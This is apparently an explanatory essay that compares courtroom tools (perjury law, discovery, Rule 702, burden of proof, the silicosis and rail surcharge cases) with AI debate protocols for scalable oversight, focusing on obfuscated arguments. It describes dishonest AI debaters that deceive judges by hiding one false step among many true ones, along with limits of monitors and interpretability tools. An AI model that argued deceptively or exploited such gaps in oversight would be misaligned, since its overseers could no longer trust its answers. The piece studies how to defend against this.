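Federal prosecutors seldom charge anyone with perjury. In the year to September 2025, the federal courts closed the cases of 14 perjury defendants, according to U.S. Courts. Thirteen pleaded guilty, and the court dismissed the other case. U.S. Courts' *Table D-2* shows that the number of defendants in new perjury cases fell from 24 in 2019 to 11 in 2023. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline* covers 62,097 people for fiscal 2025, of whom 13, or about one in 4,800, had a sentence based mainly on the perjury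 guideline.

These figures leave out state courts and don't measure how often witnesses lie. Federal judges also have other ways to punish lying. In the same year they increased 1,355 sentences because of obstruction of justice, which includes perjury but also acts such as threatening witnesses. A company in a civil case probably has more to fear from the kind of penalty Qualcomm paid.

### When silence gives a party away

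Courts can learn a lot without catching every liar. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when someone can make a good decision using only information from people who want to influence it. In the simplest case, one party knows a fact and can prove it, and can keep quiet but cannot lie. The decision-maker knows what the party wants and assumes the worst about anything left out.

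Suppose the chemical company has tested the homeowner's well and scored the contamination from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The jurors think every score is equally likely, and the company can show them the result or withhold it. If they treat silence as an average score, 5.5, a company with a score of 5 or less does better by showing its result. Jurors who realise this will take silence to mean a score between 6 and 10, or 8 on average, so a company with a 6 or a 7 will show its result too. Silence then means 8, 9 or 10, or 9 on average, so a company with an 8 does better by showing its result, and after that so does one with a 9. Only a company with a 10 has no reason to show its result, so the jurors can infer a 10 from silence.

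Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can make up for a less sophisticated decision-maker if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because each side wants to reveal what the other leaves out. The homeowner wants to show the jury a score of 10, but she first has to get it through discovery. The oath and the sanctions discourage lying, which brings a trial somewhat closer to the model's assumption that nobody can lie.

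The reasoning depends on the party knowing the fact. If many companies never test their neighbours' wells, a company's silence may mean only that it didn't test, and a company whose test result was a 10 can pass for one that never tested.

An obfuscated argument breaks this assumption, because the judge needs to know where the flaw is and neither debater knows. Scepticism does not help. If the judge assumes the worst about any debater who cannot show that every step holds, an honest debater with a long, true argument loses along with the dishonest one. In the example of the well, silence was informative because companies with good results could have disclosed them.

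The dishonest debater does know one relevant fact, that his conclusion is false. But a different assumption fails here, that the fact can be proved. The company can prove its score by producing the laboratory's report, while there may be no document that proves what somebody believes.

### Asking how the argument was made

Sometimes such a document exists. If the investor could compel the promoter to answer questions and hand over his messages, the investor's lawyer could ask how the promoter came up with his estimates, without needing to ask which ones are wrong. She might find a message telling his business partner that the place is bound to fail, or one explaining that he settled on ninety diners because nobody could check it. The investor could then keep his money without learning which estimate was wrong. Questions about method can discredit a large body of expert opinion, as they did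 when lawyers deposed the diagnosing doctors in the silicosis litigation.

Compulsion may well help against obfuscated arguments. On Barnes and Christiano's definition, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The dishonest debater is therefore hiding his own disbelief, even though nobody is hiding the flaw in the argument, and courts have tools for finding hidden facts.

Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters often cannot give their real reasons either, which partly answers this argument. Suppose the woman who has run restaurants for twenty years wants to persuade the investor that a different restaurant will succeed. She knows this from experience he does not share, so she writes him a plan with three hundred estimates. Her messages and the promoter's would both show that the conclusion came before the plan.

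Evidence that someone built an argument backwards from its conclusion proves little, but evidence that he thinks the conclusion is false is much stronger, because an honest debater has no such belief. Barnes and Christiano's answer does not address this stronger evidence. In a lawsuit against a promoter who wrote down his doubts, compelling him to disclose them could defeat an obfuscated argument.

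Subpoenas and perjury penalties would expose flawed arguments less often than this suggests. A promoter who never put his doubts in writing can deny them under oath, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove he was lying. Many long, mistaken arguments in court also come from people who believe them. If a company's hydrologist sincerely believed his mistaken figures, lawyers could read every message he ever sent and find no sign of doubt.

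Researchers want AI debate because they cannot rely on a system to report what it believes. If a debater would answer truthfully when asked whether it believed its own conclusion, they could ask it the original question in the same way and skip the debate.

### What researchers can demand of an AI debater

Researchers have powers over an AI debater that no court has over a witness. Barnes and Christiano's project relied most on the power to question a saved copy. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater picks one of her opponent's earlier statements and puts a short question to a copy of the opponent restored to the moment just after that statement. She can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer she likes.

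In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which then spills over. The honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it does, the displacement does not increase. If the term means only the ice, the ice may displace more water without any spilling. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot choose the safer meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

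Barnes and colleagues could not copy their human debaters, so they proposed playing in pairs. One partner would wait outside, then answer a question after reading the debate only up to the disputed statement. Courts do something similar when they take testimony before trial and keep witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify. But witnesses usually know what the case is about, and lawyers have usually prepared them.

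In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, questioning copies extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The argument relies on the two debaters being copies of each other, so that each knows what the other knows. The honest debater can then predict her opponent's answers and use them to locate the flaw.

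An obfuscated argument blocks that last step. Even if the copy commits to every detail of its argument and answers every question consistently, the honest debater still will not know which detail is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano also found a way to penalize exaggerated opinions, which perjury law can hardly punish. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under one common rule, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The honest debater then loses about 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one about 0.18, so honesty scores better over many debates. Expert witnesses face no comparable penalty. But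 the rule still requires someone to find out whether each claim is true, and in an argument with one false leaf in 1,024, the debaters disagree about a typical leaf by only a tenth of a percentage point.

As Irving suggested, researchers can also let one debater, B, see the context or reasoning of the opponent, A, so that "B knows what A knows". A court would refuse to give one side the other lawyer's notes, which the law protects. B's access deals with hidden facts more thoroughly than any subpoena. It does not show B where a flaw is if A has not found it, and when the debaters are copies of one model, B may already know nearly everything A knows.

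B might find a sign in A's reasoning that A thinks its conclusion is false, like the promoter's message to his partner. B already knew the conclusion was false, but the sign would give her evidence to show the judge. Researchers can look for the same sign in a model's internal activity, using tools that translate some of it into text. If such a tool were reliable, a judge could reject a deliberately obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

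Neither source is reliable enough yet. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) says that tools for reading internal activity already support monitors Anthropic uses, but are not dependable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even a perfect tool would find no sign of disbelief in a system that had made an honest mistake, as the hydrologist did with the figure for the gravel.

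## Time and outside evidence

Subpoenas and questioning under oath can only bring out what somebody already knows. When nobody knows where a flaw is, a court can still give experts time to go through the whole argument. It can also hear outside evidence that the argument's conclusion is wrong.

Suppose the chemical company's hydrologist still says that the solvent needs 22 years to reach the homeowner's well. Her experts could spend six months re-measuring every figure in his report. But if the plant has always added a marker chemical to its solvent, and a laboratory finds the marker in her well, his conclusion must be wrong, because the plant is only 15 years old. Nobody has to work out which of his figures was wrong.

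### Reading the whole argument

Barnes and Christiano wanted their judges to reach a verdict within ten minutes. Courts can take far longer. Toyota's opponents had seven engineers working on its throttle software for more than a year, and a complicated case can spend several years in discovery. A lawsuit might therefore expose some flawed arguments that a hurried judge in an AI debate would miss.

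For this to work, the argument has to be short enough for experts to finish checking it. Suppose it ends in 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and an expert needs a day to check each leaf. Ten experts would finish in about five months, which is reasonable for a large case. If the debaters split every leaf in two, and did this ten times over, there would be about a million leaves, and the same ten experts would need more than four centuries.

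The experts must also be able to tell whether a step is right when they reach it. The woman advising the restaurant investor could read all three hundred estimates in an afternoon without learning which are wrong. Given a few months, she could count the customers at neighbouring restaurants on Fridays and ask suppliers what they charge, so time helps her mainly by letting her replace guesses with measurements. In the dispute over the factors of RSA-2048, the dishonest debater makes only two statements, but a court could adjourn for ten years and still not know which one was false unless somebody had factored the number.

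### Writing the whole argument out

AI debate has a counterpart to this patient reading. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

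In their simplest protocol, the first debater writes out its entire argument step by step. The second debater reads it and names one step it believes is wrong. A person checks only that step. If the step is wrong, the first debater loses. Otherwise, it wins.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work is roughly T multiplied by the logarithm of T, so a million-step problem takes it about twenty times as much work as solving the problem alone. It can win with this much work even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The honest debater can check every step because they are all written out, whereas Bob, in the debate about prime numbers, had to be able to count the primes himself to know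 which half was wrong.

People do not always agree about a step, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the debaters are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the first debater leaves out a study because its methods have a clear flaw. The debater predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If the second debater objects, raters look at that one study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

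This version suits arguments whose conclusions change little when the judgements are slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, K. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. An argument with a thousand steps that must all hold can have a K of about a thousand. If the probability of each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that they all hold falls to 37%. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the protocol would need more of them for this argument than checking all thousand steps would. The constants in the proof are also large. Even with a K of 1, people would have to rate the disputed step millions of times, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings.

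A more serious drawback is that the first debater has to write everything out in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, explains why this may be impossible in practice. A trained system may solve a problem in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of data. A version of the solution that people could follow exists in principle, but it may be too long for any system to produce.

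Suppose the system's own reasoning takes a thousand steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another thousand. The full argument then has a million steps. To save work, the debaters might write out only the thousand short steps and expand only the one the second debater picks, for two thousand steps in total. But the obfuscated arguments problem arises again, because the first debater can fill its thousand steps with answers, one of them wrong, to questions that neither side can settle. The second debater doesn't know which step to pick and would have to expand all of them, which brings the total back to a million.

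So doubly-efficient debate works for arguments that a court with enough time could in principle have heard in full. After training, people no longer check even one step. The developers trust the first debater's answer unless the second debater points out a flaw, which is reasonable only if the second debater would have found any flaw that existed.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) dispense with the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate* because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. In one group of their protocols, a single system proves its answer to a checker who samples a few of the human judgements behind it. This works if the answer can survive some errors in those judgements. If it can survive errors in 1% of them, the checker needs something like a hundred samples, however many judgements there were. If the answer depends on every judgement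 being right, the checker may have to examine them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question, or by rephrasing it. That would help with careless mistakes, but less with an obfuscated argument, whose flawed steps look plausible to everyone.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now check arguments far longer than any person could read. They translate a proof into a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that each line follows from the definitions and the lines before it.

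In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a complete proof of this kind for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the theorem lists the basic groups from which all finite ones are built. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff turned it into 43.1 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, or nearly 3,000 lines per printed page.

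The printed proof had already needed one large repair. Mathematicians announced the theorem in 1983 with a gap in the proof and closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page paper, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The agents then found that a 1986 argument by the mathematician Walter relied on a claim that is false for one group. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the result Walter was trying to prove, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, by a different route.

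Walter's flawed step had been in print for forty years. His conclusion was true, so his paper was not an obfuscated argument, but the episode shows that specialists can overlook a bad step in an honest proof for decades and that exhaustive checking can find it. Nine days later the company released a second translation, this time of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). Length is now a much smaller obstacle to checking mathematics than it was in 2020, when Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem.

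A proof assistant would also stop a dishonest debater who built his case on claims that nobody can settle. Lean accepts a claim only with a proof, so it would reject the statement that RSA-2048 has no factor below X until somebody proved it. But it also rejects true claims that lack proofs, including most of what an expert knows from experience.

Very little of this applies in a courtroom. Lean could confirm the hydrologist's arithmetic, but not his figure for how readily water passes through the gravel. Legal documents are no easier to verify formally because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, they refer to things in the real world and people have to interpret them, if necessary in court. For example, no formal definition settles whether a company took reasonable care.

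For many mathematical problems, computer scientists can also rewrite a solution so that a checker learns something useful about whether it is correct from three randomly chosen bits, without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the main theorems behind such methods no longer hold once the steps include human judgements, which is why they use two competing debaters.

Translating a legal argument into formal language would still help by exposing unstated assumptions. In Sally Clark's case, Meadow would have had to write down that a first cot death does not make a second more likely. The hydrologist would have had to state that no buried river channel crosses the site. People would still have to decide whether the assumptions were true, including all three hundred in the restaurant investor's case.

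### A model that found too much injury

Somebody may be able to test a result even when nobody can check all the steps behind it. In *In re Rail Freight Fuel Surcharge Antitrust Litigation* (2013), companies that ship goods by rail accused four major US railroads of conspiring to fix fuel surcharges. The shippers wanted to sue together as a class, so they needed a reliable way to show that the conspiracy had harmed practically all of them. Their economist built a statistical model that estimated what each shipper would have paid without a conspiracy and compared that with what the shipper actually paid.

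The railroads applied the model to shippers whose contracts had fixed their rates before the alleged conspiracy began. A conspiracy could not have raised those rates, but the model still produced overcharges for these shippers, about as large as those for the others.

Suppose the model predicts that a shipment should have cost $1,000, and the shipper paid $1,100. The economist attributes the extra $100 to the conspiracy. If a shipper who agreed its price a year before the conspiracy also paid $100 more than the model predicts, something else must account for that difference, such as a cost the model leaves out, and it might account for the first $100 too.

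The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set aside the lower court's decision to let the shippers sue as a class and told that court to reconsider. The judges needed only the dates of some contracts and the model's results for those shippers, and did not have to identify the faulty variable or equation. In 2019 the same appeals court upheld a refusal to let the class go ahead, partly because the shippers' own model by then showed no overcharge for about one shipper in eight.

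This kind of test discredits an argument without settling whether its conclusion is true. The railroads may have conspired even if the model was useless. The test also depends on the claim that these shippers could not have been harmed. If their contracts had let the railroads adjust the surcharge later, the model might have been right about them. But a judge can check this by reading the contracts, which is much easier than auditing the model.

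### Ten thousand cases of silicosis

Outside evidence also helped expose thousands of unreliable medical diagnoses in a federal court in Texas. Silicosis is an incurable scarring of the lungs caused by breathing fine silica dust, which comes from work such as sandblasting. Its most common form takes fifteen years or more to develop.

About 40 people filed silicosis claims in Mississippi courts in 2000, about 76 in 2001, and 10,642 in 2002. Judge Janis Graham Jack (2005), in *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, calculated that the state should expect about eight new cases a year, based on Mississippi's 13 recorded silicosis deaths in ten years and a Michigan study that found 6.44 living patients for every death. In a footnote, the District Court, S.D. Texas (2005) also gave an epidemiologist's higher estimate of 36 to 73 cases a year, which is still less than 1% of the claims filed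 in 2002.

These figures could not show which claims were false. They also had a possible innocent explanation, since lawyers who advertise for clients might find people who had been ill for years without knowing why. But someone outside the lawsuits should have noticed a real outbreak on this scale, and state health officials had seen no increase.

By late 2003, federal judges had begun to send the cases to Jack for the stages before trial. The cases eventually involved more than 10,000 claimants and more than 250 companies. The companies proposed to investigate every claimant, at 440 a year, which would have taken over twenty years. The claimants' lawyers proposed to study 240 representative claimants. Jack adopted neither plan. She had already ordered every claimant to submit a sworn fact sheet with details of their illness, exposure to silica and doctors.

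The fact sheets showed a pattern that could not be seen in any single claim. More than 9,000 claimants named about 8,000 doctors between them, but only twelve doctors had diagnosed the silicosis. These twelve were almost never the claimants' own doctors and often worked in a different state.

In October 2004 the companies' lawyers questioned one of the doctors, George Martindale, under oath. His name was on 3,617 diagnoses, but he testified that he had not diagnosed anybody and did not know the criteria for silicosis. A screening company called N&M had paid him $35 for each report on a chest X-ray. He thought he was giving a second opinion after another doctor had examined the patient.

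Jack then had the diagnosing doctors and two screening companies testify over three days in February 2005. One of the companies, N&M, whose owners had no medical training, had X-rayed people in car parks and helped generate about 6,757 of the claims. One law firm paid it $750 for each person who was diagnosed and became a client, and nothing for anybody else. At least 4,031 of N&M's claimants had also claimed for asbestosis, a different lung disease that specialists hardly ever see in the same patient as silicosis.

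The most damaging evidence concerned Ray Harron, a radiologist who had read X-rays of 1,807 of the claimants for earlier asbestos cases. In 99% of those readings, he had reported only the irregular scars typical of asbestosis. When he read X-rays of the same people for the silica cases, he found evidence of silicosis in all of them. When a lawyer confronted him with examples, he asked for a lawyer of his own and did not return to the stand. Jack attributed the reversals to bias and concluded that the diagnoses as a whole were "manufactured for money."

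Her formal ruling was much narrower. Of the 111 cases before her, she sent 90 back to state courts because the companies had not shown that federal courts had jurisdiction. She therefore had no power to exclude the doctors' testimony in those cases, though she hoped the state judges would use her findings. She excluded the testimony of Harron and another doctor, Levy, in a single case with 100 claimants. The law firm in that case had to pay 1% of the companies' costs for the hearings, about $8,250 by her estimate. Another 19 cases had to wait for a decision on jurisdiction, and she recommended sending the last one to a court in Georgia.

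### Why the silicosis claims fell apart

The claims still collapsed soon afterwards. They were much easier to expose than an obfuscated argument would be, because nearly all the diagnoses had the same faults. The lawyers could find these faults almost regardless of which diagnoses they examined first, whereas random checks of an obfuscated argument would probably miss its two or three flawed steps.

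Some people also knew what was wrong. The screening companies had divided the work so finely that each doctor could assume somebody else had made the real diagnosis. Harron let typists turn the boxes he had ticked on a form into a written diagnosis, which he did not read. But each person knew what he or she had left undone, so a judge could piece the process together by questioning them one after another.

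One part of the case does resemble an obfuscated argument. Jack wrote that each of the claimants' lawyers must have known that at least some of the claims were false, even if they could not say which. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows the same about her opponent's steps. The difference is that a proper examination could have settled almost any of these claims. A specialist told the court that he takes 60 to 90 minutes to decide whether someone has silicosis. At 75 minutes per person, twelve doctors like him could have examined 10,000 people in about six and a half months.

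Evidence that discredits a whole method also casts doubt on the method's true conclusions. Clark Kirkland testified in the same hearings shortly before a lung transplant. He was one of only two claimants Jack felt able to call genuinely ill.

Carroll, Dixon and colleagues (2009), in *The Abuse of Medical Diagnostic Practices in Mass Litigation*, called the exposure of diagnostic abuse in silica litigation a significant success for the courts, but warned that there was no guarantee the courts would uncover similar practices again. *Diagnostic Abuse in Silica Litigation* (2009), a summary from their employer, RAND, shows how much depended on circumstances. Because one judge had all the cases, she could see that the same few doctors kept appearing. The leading defence firm had enough clients to share the cost of a large database, and it could compare the new claims with earlier asbestos claims.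 Some other defence lawyers had preferred to settle.

RAND also asks why the courts had not uncovered such abuses in the asbestos litigation, which was much larger. This question makes it harder to treat the silicosis case as typical, because the screening companies had started out by finding asbestos claimants.

### Whether AI debate can have outside evidence

Barnes had outside evidence in her debate about the water pipes, since the false conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. But the judge would have had to understand why it allowed one. Outside evidence is most useful when it is far easier to assess than the argument it refutes, as with the dates on the rail contracts.

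For many of the questions that debate is meant to answer, evidence like that does not exist yet or costs too much. The restaurant investor could find out whether the plan was sound by waiting a year, but by then he would have lost his money. An AI company that suspects an AI agent of faking a result in a research paper can sometimes repeat the experiment. A different result would give the company good reason to distrust the paper, but would not show where the paper went wrong. The company would not have the resources to do this for every paper, and some results would take months to reproduce.

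A debater can also test an opponent's method, as the railroads did with the economist's model. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the second debater give the first a related problem whose answer the second already knows. For example, if an argument depends on claims about the factors of enormous numbers, the second debater could multiply two large primes and ask the first to factor the product. If the first debater can't, the judge has reason to think its original claims were guesses. The second debater needs a way to build hard problems whose answers it knows, and the proposal works in some examples and fails in others.

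Researchers could also compare what one system says in different debates, much as the companies' lawyers compared Harron's readings. A system that treats the same claim as true or false depending on which helps it is probably not reporting what it believes. This comparison would catch careless dishonesty, but a debater that invents new claims with even odds for each argument would seldom contradict itself.

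### When a few fact checks make a judge worse

Giving a judge limited access to outside facts can do harm. In 2026 one researcher had an AI model invent three fictional continents, with their own politics and histories, and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) then debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both debaters could read the full description of the continent. The judge, either the same model or a much smaller one, could only submit a few factual claims from the debate to another copy of the larger model, which checked them against the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

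| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest wins, larger judge | Dishonest wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The dishonest debater fooled the larger judge in 1.9% of debates with no fact checks and in 8.8% with a single check. The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one and found two main causes. In some, the judge asked about a broadly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it over a detail. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no". In other debates, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then gave that debater too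 much credit for it. The first problem was more common with the larger judge, and the second with the smaller one.

The fact-checker's errors were partly a fault of the experiment's design, and the models were far from the strongest available in 2026. The first four rows are each based on 318 debates per judge, but the last is based on only 39, too few to show that twenty checks are better than none. Each debate consisted of six short statements, so the dishonest side had no room to build an obfuscated argument.

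The second cause is still a plausible danger for a judge who faces an obfuscated argument, because nearly all the steps she could check would be true. If she confirmed five of the restaurant promoter's three hundred estimates, she might trust the plan more, although she would have learned almost nothing about whether the restaurant would make a profit. The railroads' check was more useful because it tested the whole model's output. The railroads also had a strong reason to look for such a check, while a judge choosing a few facts for herself may not think of one.

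## Who loses when nobody can find the flaw

Suppose no marker chemical is found in the homeowner's well. Both hydrologists have testified, the jurors cannot tell whose report is wrong, and the court still has to decide for one side. Courts settle such cases with a rule, fixed in advance, about which side loses. Researchers have built a debate format around a similar rule, and in both settings some true claims lose because of it.

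### The burden of proof

In most US civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. If a homeowner claims that solvent from a company's plant reached her well, and the jurors think this is exactly as likely as not, she loses. The company does not have to prove that the solvent went somewhere else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains how to derive such a standard by comparing the harms of the two mistakes a court can make. A verdict against the defendant makes sense when the odds that he is liable exceed the harm of wrongly holding him liable divided by the harm of wrongly letting him off. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the odds must be better than one to one, which means a probability above 50%. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting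 a guilty one, the probability must be above 90%.

These thresholds assume that jurors have a useful probability to compare with them. Suppose a hundred homeowners each sue a different company for contaminating their well, and fifty of the companies did it. The evidence is so intricate that every jury is undecided. If all the homeowners lose, fifty people with valid claims get nothing, and if they all win, fifty innocent companies pay. Either way, fifty verdicts are wrong, and the burden of proof only determines who is harmed by them.

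The side without the burden of proof therefore gains from confusion. The company's lawyers want the jury to believe that the solvent needs 22 years to reach the well, but they can also win if the jury gives up on the question. A report that nobody can follow may help them nearly as much as a convincing one. The homeowner's claim can be true and still fail because it takes too many steps to explain.

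The same rule protects a defendant from an obfuscated argument by a plaintiff. The restaurant investor is in the defendant's position because he keeps his money unless the promoter persuades him. He is safe from the promoter's three hundred estimates, but he will also turn away honest owners whose plans are just as hard to check.

### Showing that a method is reliable

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert witness must satisfy the judge before the expert can testify. It must show, on the same more-likely-than-not standard, that the testimony will help the fact-finder, is based on enough facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

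The 2023 amendment wrote that standard into the rule and tightened the wording of the last requirement. According to the committee note quoted in Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*, the amendment clarified that the standard applies to the three reliability requirements added in 2000.

This burden falls on whoever offers the expert, so the company has to defend its hydrologist's method even though the homeowner has to prove the case as a whole. But losing an expert can hurt the homeowner more. If the judge excludes her hydrologist, she may have no evidence left that the solvent reached her well, and the case can end there, whereas she still has to persuade the jury if the judge excludes the company's hydrologist.

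The committee's 2000 notes on the rule quote an appeal court's statement that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible. This standard can exclude a long argument with one bad step only if somebody finds the step. The notes also list questions that a judge can ask without finding it, including whether anyone has tested the technique, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the expert developed the opinion only for the lawsuit. If the restaurant promoter had forecast profits for ten earlier restaurants and nine had failed, a judge could reject his method without reading the eleventh plan.

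Another passage in the notes comes close to what an honest debater needs. When an expert claims to follow professional standards but reaches a conclusion that others in the field would not reach, the judge may fairly suspect that the expert has misapplied the method. The woman who has run restaurants for twenty years could give the judge grounds for that suspicion, but an expert who is right before everybody else would also arouse it.

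Judges are not supposed to use Rule 702 to decide which side is right. According to the notes on the rule, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and rejecting expert testimony was the exception in the years after *Daubert*. Under the notes, two experts who contradict each other can both testify if each uses an accepted method, even though at least one of them must be wrong. The rule keeps out some unreliable methods, but a long report built from accepted methods will usually reach the jury with its errors intact.

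### Many steps that each look sound

A plaintiff has to prove several separate things, which lawyers call elements. Suppose the homeowner's case depends on two elements, that the company was careless and that its solvent reached her well. The jurors think each is 70% likely, and neither makes the other more likely. Each element passes the test, but the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which fails it.

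The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this difficulty, now known as the conjunction problem, prominent in 1977. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, illustrate it with the three elements of a negligence case. If the plaintiff proves each element to 60%, the whole claim is 21.6% likely. She wins with a claim that is probably false if the jury considers the elements one by one, but loses if it considers the whole claim, even though she has proved everything the law asked of her.

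The combined probability drops less when the elements support each other. If a careless company is more likely to have leaked solvent, the second element might be 90% likely once the jurors accept the first. The chance of both is then 63%, and the homeowner wins on either approach.

A legal claim has only a few elements, but the evidence for one of them can involve a long chain of reasoning. If an argument has twenty steps that must all hold, and each is independently 95% likely, the whole argument is only 36% likely. For the argument to be more than 50% likely, each step would have to be about 96.6% likely.

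A fact-finder will have trouble judging a long argument. If she accepts it whenever each step seems probable enough, she will accept an obfuscated argument, because nearly all its steps are true and the false ones look as good as the rest. If she instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps, she will reject the obfuscated argument, but also most honest arguments of the same length.

Some legal scholars deny that a claim's probability should be found by multiplying the probabilities of its elements. Kevin Clermont, in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, defends the law's practice with the rule that a claim is as strong as its weakest element. If the plaintiff proves one element to 0.70 and the other to 0.60, the claim stands at 0.60, and the plaintiff wins. Whatever its merits for two or three elements, this rule would be dangerous for long arguments. An argument with twenty steps,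 each at 0.95, would stand at 0.95, and so would one with a thousand. A dishonest debater could therefore spread doubt across many steps, and the accumulated doubt would not count against him.

### Comparing whole stories

The main alternative is to compare the two sides' explanations instead of giving each element a probability. Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argued in 2008 that the side whose version of events best explains the evidence should win, a view known as relative plausibility. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had earlier proposed that jurors already do roughly this, building stories from the evidence and choosing the one that is the most coherent, the most complete and the best fit with the evidence.

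Suppose the company blames an old dry cleaner's shop for the solvent in the well. Its story also has parts that must all be true: the shop used the same solvent, spilled enough of it, and stood where the groundwater would carry the spill to the well. If a juror did attach numbers, the homeowner's story might be 49% likely and the company's 20%, so the homeowner would win the comparison. The remaining 31% belongs to explanations that neither side has offered and no longer counts against her alone.

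This removes the oddity that only the plaintiff's story has the probabilities of its steps multiplied together. It also means that a plaintiff can win with a story that is probably false, if the defendant's is even less likely. Multiplying twenty steps at 95% each gives her story a probability of about 36%. It could beat a rival story at 10%, although the chance that neither is true would be 54%.

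Relative plausibility helps less with an obfuscated argument. The fact-finder has to weigh two large arguments as wholes, which Barnes and colleagues designed their debates to avoid. A promoter with three hundred well-chosen estimates has a rich and coherent story. His critic does better if she can tell one of her own, for example that the last five restaurants on the street closed within a year for lack of customers. If she can say only that his plan has a mistake somewhere, she has almost no story to compare with his.

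### A debate format with a burden of proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for a critic in that position. In the older format, the honest debater had to choose which part of her opponent's argument to attack, and she lost if she could not tell where the flaw was. In the new format, she only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and her opponent has to show that her estimates are wrong.

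The July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues sets out the rules. One system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The debate then runs through several rounds:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right.
2. It divides that claim into a small number of subclaims.
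3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, works out whether the claim would be true in that case, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it named, and loses if it is in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

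In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. The stakes rise each round so that a prover who has told the truth throughout can recover whatever it lost earlier to a lying estimator.

The comparison between rounds stops the estimator from doubting everything. Suppose the restaurant adviser plays the estimator and says the plan has a 10% chance of success. If she then gives probabilities for its parts that imply an 80% chance, the promoter can say her 10% was too low and collect the difference. If she lies about the parts too, to stay consistent, she will eventually have to give a false probability for something a person can check.

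### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose the plan has ten estimates, all of which must be right for the restaurant to make a profit. Exactly one is wrong, and neither the promoter nor the adviser knows which. In the older format, the adviser had a one-in-ten chance of attacking the faulty estimate, and if the promoter split that estimate into ten more, her chance of finding the flaw fell to one in a hundred.

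Now she can answer that exactly one of the ten estimates is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each estimate is then 90% likely to be right, but the chance that all ten are right is zero. She can give these probabilities without finding the flaw, and they are consistent with her view that the restaurant will fail.

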